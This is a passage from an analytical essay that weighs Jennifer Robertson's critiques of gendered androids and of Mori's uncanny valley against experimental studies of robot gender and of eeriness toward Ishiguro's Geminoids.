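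Public money therefore supported work with a female android that acquired a male counterpart, and with the Telenoid, which has no obvious gender. Funding can explain why such expensive machines exist, and perhaps why their makers look for uses in hospitals, but not why a particular android is a woman. Robertson claims only that robots tend to embody their funders' values, so the Telenoid alone does not refute her. But to support even that claim, she would need evidence that funders influenced a design, or a comparison between laboratories with different sources of money.

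Felix Borthwick, who reviewed her book in 2020 as a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo, makes the related complaint that its main thesis is unsurprising. Much of the evidence comes from media texts, including government ones, which scholars already expect to reflect the dominant ideology. He praises her use of "cultural genitals" as the book's most provocative theoretical idea. But he counts only two sustained passages of ethnography, one about trying on a robotic exoskeleton and one about a prototype robot house.

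The thin ethnography is a bigger problem for Robertson's reading of the androids than the unsurprising thesis, which can still be right. She interviewed many roboticists and visited their laboratories, so her description of their assumptions has some basis. But neither passage shows roboticists deciding what an android should look like, for example a team choosing a woman's face over a man's and giving its reasons at the time.

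Borthwick also objects that Robertson treats robots as wholly determined by the inequalities of their makers' society, and so takes little account of what happens once people live with them. He qualifies this objection because the robots of the time could do so little. Robertson's statements are less deterministic than he suggests. She told White that owners tend to give even the Roomba vacuum cleaner a name and a gender, so roboticists are not the only people who gender robots. Her 2016 essay ends by suggesting that, with the right script and direction, Wakamaru and Geminoid-F might yet become gender radicals.

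### Experiments on robot gender

If androids reinforce gender roles, a robot's gender should at least change how people see it. Perugia and Lisy reviewed the experiments on this question. They searched five databases in May 2021, found 553 papers and kept 35, with 3,902 participants in total. They included only studies that gave the same humanoid at least two genders, so that differences between robot models could not explain the results. Most experimenters changed the voice, often along with the name. Some used the same markers as Robertson's theatre examples, such as a bow tie for the male robot.

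The studies measured 132 outcomes, and the robot's gender had a significant effect of its own on 22 of them, or 17 percent. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual threshold. Gender mainly affected stereotyping. People tended to see female robots as warmer and better suited to stereotypically female tasks, and one study found the reverse pattern for male robots. Gender had no significant effect of its own on any measure of how competent, likeable or acceptable people found the robot. These findings support Robertson's claim that a few gender markers are enough to make people apply human expectations to a robot. They also give designers little reason to use the markers, since people generally didn't like a robot more for having a gender.

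Another 32 outcomes depended on the robot's gender combined with another factor. In one study, every participant was willing to follow health advice from a childlike male robot, but only half would follow it from an adult-sounding female one. In another, men liked male robots that firmly refused an immoral request but disliked female robots that did so. Children generally responded better to a robot of their own gender, while the results for adults were mixed.

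Perugia and Lisy also looked at five later papers, published up to May 2022, three of them on service robots. One of these three found that customers were more satisfied with a female robot, and another that they felt more comfortable with a robot of their own gender. A company that gives a receptionist robot a woman's face may therefore be responding to its customers' preferences, like the factory in *R.U.R.* Perugia and Lisy do not think designers have to follow such preferences. They recommend using gendered robots to challenge people's expectations about who does which job, as a male android nurse might.

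The evidence has weaknesses. Only 19 of the 35 papers tested statistically whether participants saw the robot as the intended gender. Most of the significant effects came from studies that used pictures, and the review names no silicone androids. The results may underestimate the effect of a machine like Actroid-F, which combines a woman's face, hair, clothes and voice. Perugia cites her own earlier research, in which robots with more gendered features attracted more stereotyping, especially if they were female.

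Robertson's conclusion also depends on a link between how people see robots and how they treat one another. Perugia and Lisy say researchers still need to find out whether stereotyping a robot changes people's attitudes to other humans. Actroid-F and Kurokawa would be a good pair to start with, because they have the same face.

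## Robertson's case against the uncanny valley

Mori's advice would have ruled out both Actroid-F and Kurokawa, because they share a face copied from a real woman. Robertson criticises the gender roles such androids perform, but she doesn't think fear of the uncanny valley should stop anyone from building them. In *No Place for Robots* she objects to the English translation of Mori's idea, his treatment of disabled people, his assumption that everyone reacts alike and his neglect of time.

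### *Bukimi* and "uncanny"

Robertson breaks *bukimi* into *bu*, "bad", and *kimi*, "feeling", and lists its meanings as spooky, eerie, ominous, disconcerting or frightening. The art critic Jasia Reichardt introduced the phrase "uncanny valley" in a 1978 book on robots, before anyone had translated the whole essay. Karl MacDorman, who studies human-computer interaction at Indiana University, translated it in 2005 as a quick favour for a Japanese colleague and later called his translation sloppy. When he and Kageki published a corrected translation in 2012, he kept "uncanny valley" because it was already widespread, although he uses "eerie" in his own articles.

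Robertson objects that the word "uncanny" leads readers to the wrong authors. In 1906 the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch wrote about doubting whether a seemingly living being is alive, or whether a lifeless object might be. Sigmund Freud discussed Jentsch in his 1919 essay on the uncanny and traced the feeling to repressed infantile complexes. Mori's essay cites neither, and Robertson told White that Mori knew nothing about Freud's thesis. Reichardt may have intended the allusion. Holbo (2018), in *The History of the Uncanny Valley?*, notes that Wikipedia suggests she was unaware of the precedent, while a 2009 paper speculates that she meant to make the link.

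Robertson is right about Mori's sources, but two writers can describe the same feeling without one having read the other. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, points out that Mori's two frightening scenes match Jentsch's two doubts. In one scene, a woman shakes a hand that looks alive and finds that it is artificial. In the other, a man is among lifeless mannequins when they suddenly start to move.

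Robertson also blames the mistranslation for the wide use of the concept and the criticism of it. This is plausible for literary critics who read Mori through Freud, but less so for experimenters, many of whom ask people how *eerie* a robot is, which is the word Robertson prefers.

The experimenters have more trouble with *shinwakan*, the vertical axis of Mori's graph. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2009), in *My Robotic Doppelgänger*, consulted several Japanese linguists, could not find the word in any dictionary and settled on "likeability". Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, measured both likeability and eeriness and found the two ratings almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.13), so an experimenter who measures only likeability may miss the eeriness that gave the valley its name.

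Robertson searched Google Scholar to show who writes about the uncanny valley. She found 32 English-language entries for the 1970s, 1,400 for 2000 to 2010 and more than 11,100 for the following decade, though her main text gives nearly 11,100 as the total since 1970. She found four Japanese-language articles published between 1970 and 2000, two of them by Mori, and 246 between 2010 and 2020. Seventy-eight of the 246 were about Ishiguro's Geminoids, and many of the others were essentially duplicates. She concludes that, apart from the work on Ishiguro, the valley is largely a preoccupation of English-speaking scholars.

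The counts are a better measure of publication language than of interest. Japanese engineers often publish in English, and both Bartneck's and Złotowski's papers have several Japanese co-authors, including Ishiguro. MacDorman also finds a much older Japanese version of the idea. The playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724) told a friend about a court lady who ordered a wooden statue of the man she loved, exact down to his pores and the number of his teeth. Up close, she found it vacant and eerie. She soon got rid of it, and her passion for the man cooled too.

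Robertson's last point about Mori's meaning is that he intended the valley as advice for robot designers, not as science, as he explained in his interview with Kageki. She is right that his graphs are impressionistic, with no fixed intervals on the axes. But the advice is good only if people do react badly to robots that look almost human, which experimenters can test. Mori appreciated their research, though he thought that measuring brain waves would not explain why we feel eerie.

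### The disabled person on the graph

Mori drew separate curves for things that stay still and things that move. On the moving curve, as Robertson describes the Japanese original, a zombie is at the bottom of the valley. The myoelectric hand, which responds to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, is next on the way up, followed by the "physically disabled person" (*shintai shōgaisha*). The *bunraku* puppet, the ill person and the healthy person are all above the horizontal axis. Mori therefore ranked a disabled human being below a puppet, both in how much affinity people feel and in likeness to a human.

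MacDorman's 2012 translation replaced Mori's graphs with new ones and left out the disabled person. Robertson suggests he did this out of respect, but she restored the entry in her own version because it shows what Mori assumed. According to Gorelets' *The Uncanny Valley Expanded and Uncut*, Mori reviewed the translation, so he presumably accepted the omission. In 2025 MacDorman himself remarked that the graph ranks a puppet as more human than the prosthetic hand "or even its limbless user".

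A disabled person is no less like a human being than a healthy one, so the position on the horizontal axis can't be defended as a report of prejudice. One could defend the low position on the vertical axis that way, since people may feel uneasy around someone with a visible disability.

MacDorman's explanation of the horizontal axis strengthens the case against Mori. He argues that Mori mixed physical resemblance with the idea a figure represents. The Noh theatre mask of a wise old man ranks as far more human than the mask of an emaciated man, which represents a ghost from hell, though the old man's mask is no more realistic. In an unpublished comment of 2005, Mori proposed placing the face of a Buddhist statue beyond the healthy person, as the ideal human. Borody (2013), in *The Japanese Roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist Inspired Concept of "The Uncanny Valley"*, also connects the essay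 to Mori's Buddhism. If the axis measures closeness to an ideal, Mori's ideal excluded disabled bodies, which is what Robertson accuses him of.

Robertson finds the same bias in Mori's prose. Mori describes how the "average, healthy person" reacts to a prosthetic hand, and imagines a woman shrieking when she shakes one in dim light. Robertson objects to the stereotype of the squeamish woman and to the omission of the wearer's point of view. In her reading, Mori makes the wearer responsible for disturbing everyone else. The bias persists in robotics. Bartneck and colleagues considered exposing the Geminoid's machinery to make it look less human, but decided that the exposed parts looked too much like a severe injury, and explained that people generally find the sick or injured disturbing.

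Robertson told White that Mori, a teenager during the Second World War, seemed to have forgotten the disabled veterans around him, many of whom wore artificial limbs. But Mori had worked on artificial fingers before he wrote the essay, which suggests otherwise. Frumer (2025) traces the phrase *bukimi no tani* to the Japanese development of myoelectric prostheses in the 1960s. Frumer also argues, in the abstract of an earlier lecture, *Manufacturing Hands* (2020), that Japanese designers based their understanding of how robots move on analyses of working human hands. For Mori, then, a prosthetic hand and a robot were closely related engineering problems.

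Many people who needed prostheses in postwar Japan were civilians who had lost limbs in the fire bombings. A lifelike hand helped them hide the injury. This mattered particularly to women, because people considered a disfigured woman undesirable as a bride. In his handshake scene, Mori describes the moment when such a disguise fails. This history makes his interest in that moment easier to understand, but he still tells it from the perspective of the person who shrieks.

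Mori's practical advice is harder to criticise. Robertson uses the term "cyborg-ableism" for the way robotic prosthetics uphold the non-disabled body as the ideal. A hand with imitation veins and fingerprints fits that description better than the stylish, unlifelike hand Mori preferred. Robertson praises the imaginative, unnatural-looking prostheses of Sophie de Oliveira Barata, who founded the Alternative Limb Project in 2011, and the industrial designer Shunji Yamanaka. Mori had recommended something similar about forty years earlier. Swisswuff's *Masahiro Moti and prosthetic arms*, written from practical experience, confirms Mori's prediction and says that a red hand, or a white arm from a shop-window mannequin, can put other people entirely at ease.

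Mori and Robertson have different reasons for choosing such a hand. Mori wanted to spare the observer, while Robertson is concerned with the wearer. She also points out that most Japanese prosthetics makers still produce lifelike limbs, which let people live almost as if they had no disability. She can consistently defend both kinds of limb if the wearer makes the choice.

### Whether everyone has the same valley

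While reading Mori's original essay, Robertson realised that people create the uncanny valley themselves when they suddenly find something disconcerting, rather than falling into one that is already there. One person may therefore experience it where another doesn't. She thinks Mori treated the reaction as universal and ignored influences such as age, gender, disability, education, religion and cultural background.

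This is a good objection to treating the valley as a natural law, as she thinks scholars have done. It is a weaker objection to the advice, because a designer only needs to know how most people will react.

MacDorman gives reasons to expect a widespread reaction. Children learn from infancy to read human faces and bodies expertly, so as adults they notice small errors in a face, such as eyes set slightly too far apart. A figure that combines human and mechanical features also gives conflicting evidence of what it is. Złotowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys spent less time looking at realistic synthetic monkey faces than at either real or unrealistic ones. If the monkeys were avoiding the realistic faces, culture can't fully explain the reaction. But people become expert at reading faces through experience, which leaves room for the differences Robertson expects.

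The experiments on Ishiguro's androids can't measure most of those differences, because nearly all the participants were young Japanese students from the region around Osaka and Kyoto. Bartneck and colleagues did check for gender and found it made no difference to their results. They also worried, contrary to Robertson's argument, that if the valley is in the observer, a developer can blame people for disliking a robot instead of fixing it.

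### How long the eerie feeling lasts

Mori's graph has no axis for time. Robertson thinks any shock passes quickly, and told White that even if the woman in Mori's story screamed, she would recover "in seconds". Her evidence is a test by Ishiguro and his co-authors in which, she reports, observers needed two seconds to realise that a body making slight postural adjustments was an android. Ishiguro's group concluded that an android could avoid the uncanny valley in very brief encounters. Robertson uses the same result to argue that the eerie feeling lasts only a second or two.

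The result can't support Robertson's conclusion, because two seconds is the time people took to recognise the android, and a feeling that starts with recognition could last any length of time. Bartneck and colleagues, citing Ishiguro, treat two seconds as the longest anyone had managed to fool participants. Złotowski and colleagues write that people take a Geminoid for a human for several seconds, until they notice slight imperfections that lead to a negative feeling. By their account, the unpleasantness starts at about the time Robertson says it ends.

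Her better argument is in a footnote, where she borrows Jentsch's idea that "force of habit" can greatly reduce uncanniness. She made a similar point to White, saying that people meet different-looking bodies all the time and quickly adapt. This claim is about adapting over repeated encounters, so it could be true even if the first shock lasts for minutes.

### Tests with Ishiguro's androids

Bartneck and colleagues had 32 students each meet three figures: Ishiguro, Geminoid HI-1, and HI-1 with its glasses replaced by a visor with lights, which was supposed to make it look less human. The student sat a metre away, answered one simple question, such as "What is your age?", and then filled in a questionnaire in another room. The figures looked around and made small movements for half of the students and stared straight ahead for the other half.

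The students rated Ishiguro as significantly more humanlike than either android, but their ratings of the three did not differ significantly in likeability (p = .54) or eeriness (p = .26). Movement made no significant difference to either rating, although Mori had said that it deepens the valley. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis should no longer hold back the development of realistic androids.

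That conclusion is too strong for a small experiment. When the researchers analysed only each student's first meeting, with ten or eleven students per figure, they could not even detect that the man was more humanlike than his copies. Their failure to find a difference in eeriness is therefore weak evidence that there was none. They also acknowledge that the students may have judged the android by a lower standard, as likeable *for a robot*. Since the experiment had no robot from Mori's first peak, it could not show whether people would have preferred one.

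Złotowski and colleagues made that comparison and repeated it. They analysed data from 58 people, each of whom met either Geminoid HI-2 or Robovie R2, a machine-like robot with a head and hands. To make sure HI-2 fell into the valley, they gave it a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements. After a short introductory video, each participant chatted with the robot and then had two job interviews with it, in which the robot was either encouraging or rude. The procedure took about an hour.

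| Average eeriness, from 1 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Geminoid HI-2, all meetings | 3.31 |
| Robovie R2, all meetings | 3.01 |
| Both robots, after the first meeting | 3.25 |
| Both robots, after the third meeting | 3.11 |

Eeriness ratings fell over repeated meetings, as Robertson would expect, but only by 0.14 points, and the direct comparison of the first and third meetings was not quite significant (p = .08). The difference in eeriness between the two robots stayed about the same. By the third meeting, participants found HI-2 about as eerie as they had found Robovie after the first. A test of automatic associations, based on how quickly participants sorted words, showed no significant change. Friendly behavior made Robovie more likeable but did not make HI-2 significantly more likeable.

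These figures are hard to reconcile with a feeling that disappears within seconds. They don't quite rule it out, because participants rated the robot on a laptop behind a screen and may have been remembering a brief shock. The android's mismatched voice may also have prolonged the eeriness. In interviews after talking to an android at an Ars Electronica festival, most visitors did not report an uncanny feeling. HI-1's earlier visitors also said their nervousness faded as they talked.

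Złotowski and colleagues noted that almost all previous studies of the uncanny valley had used pictures or videos. They wrote that researchers may be studying an artificial problem if the effect disappears once people deal with a robot in person. Robertson reaches much the same practical conclusion.

### MacDorman's defence

Robertson told White that the literature debunking the valley was already "quite extensive". MacDorman's 2025 survey gives a very different impression. He reports that a 2022 meta-analysis he wrote with Alexander Diel and Sarah Weigelt identified 488 papers on the subject, 354 of them with empirical studies. The average of the 247 effects measured was large. He adds that large-scale studies have reproduced the valley's shape.

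The meta-analysis is much stronger evidence than Bartneck's study of 32 students, and it suggests that almost-human figures tend to seem eerie. However, a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers are more likely to publish studies that find it. This one also doesn't show how long the feeling lasts, because the studies it averages measured only first impressions.

MacDorman also reports a finding by Yam, Gong and Xu (2024) that bears more directly on time. People who saw humanlike robots for 50 milliseconds found them about as eerie as people who saw them for three seconds. If the feeling faded within a second or two, one might expect lower ratings after the longer look. The result also suggests that eeriness doesn't depend on the surprise of discovering that an apparent person is a machine, since 50 milliseconds leaves little time to be fooled first. But a rating given after three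 seconds is weak evidence of how people would feel during an hour-long conversation.

Even a brief feeling of eeriness could have lasting effects, because someone who walks away from an android in the first second never gets used to it. MacDorman cites research in which people immediately rejected eerie avatars through an automatic process that suppressed further evaluation.

In an experiment of his own, however, participants enjoyed a story more when the doctor in it was computer-animated, even though they rated him as eerier than the real actor he was modeled on. They played a patient talking to one of the two versions of the doctor on a screen. The eeriness seemed to do harm only when the doctor was a good man who came to a bad end. In that case, empathy contributed less to people's enjoyment of the animated version.

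MacDorman still advises robot designers to prefer stylised figures, but he accepts that a work can move an audience even when it falls in the uncanny valley. His example is *Sayonara*, the play in which Geminoid-F reads poetry to a dying woman.
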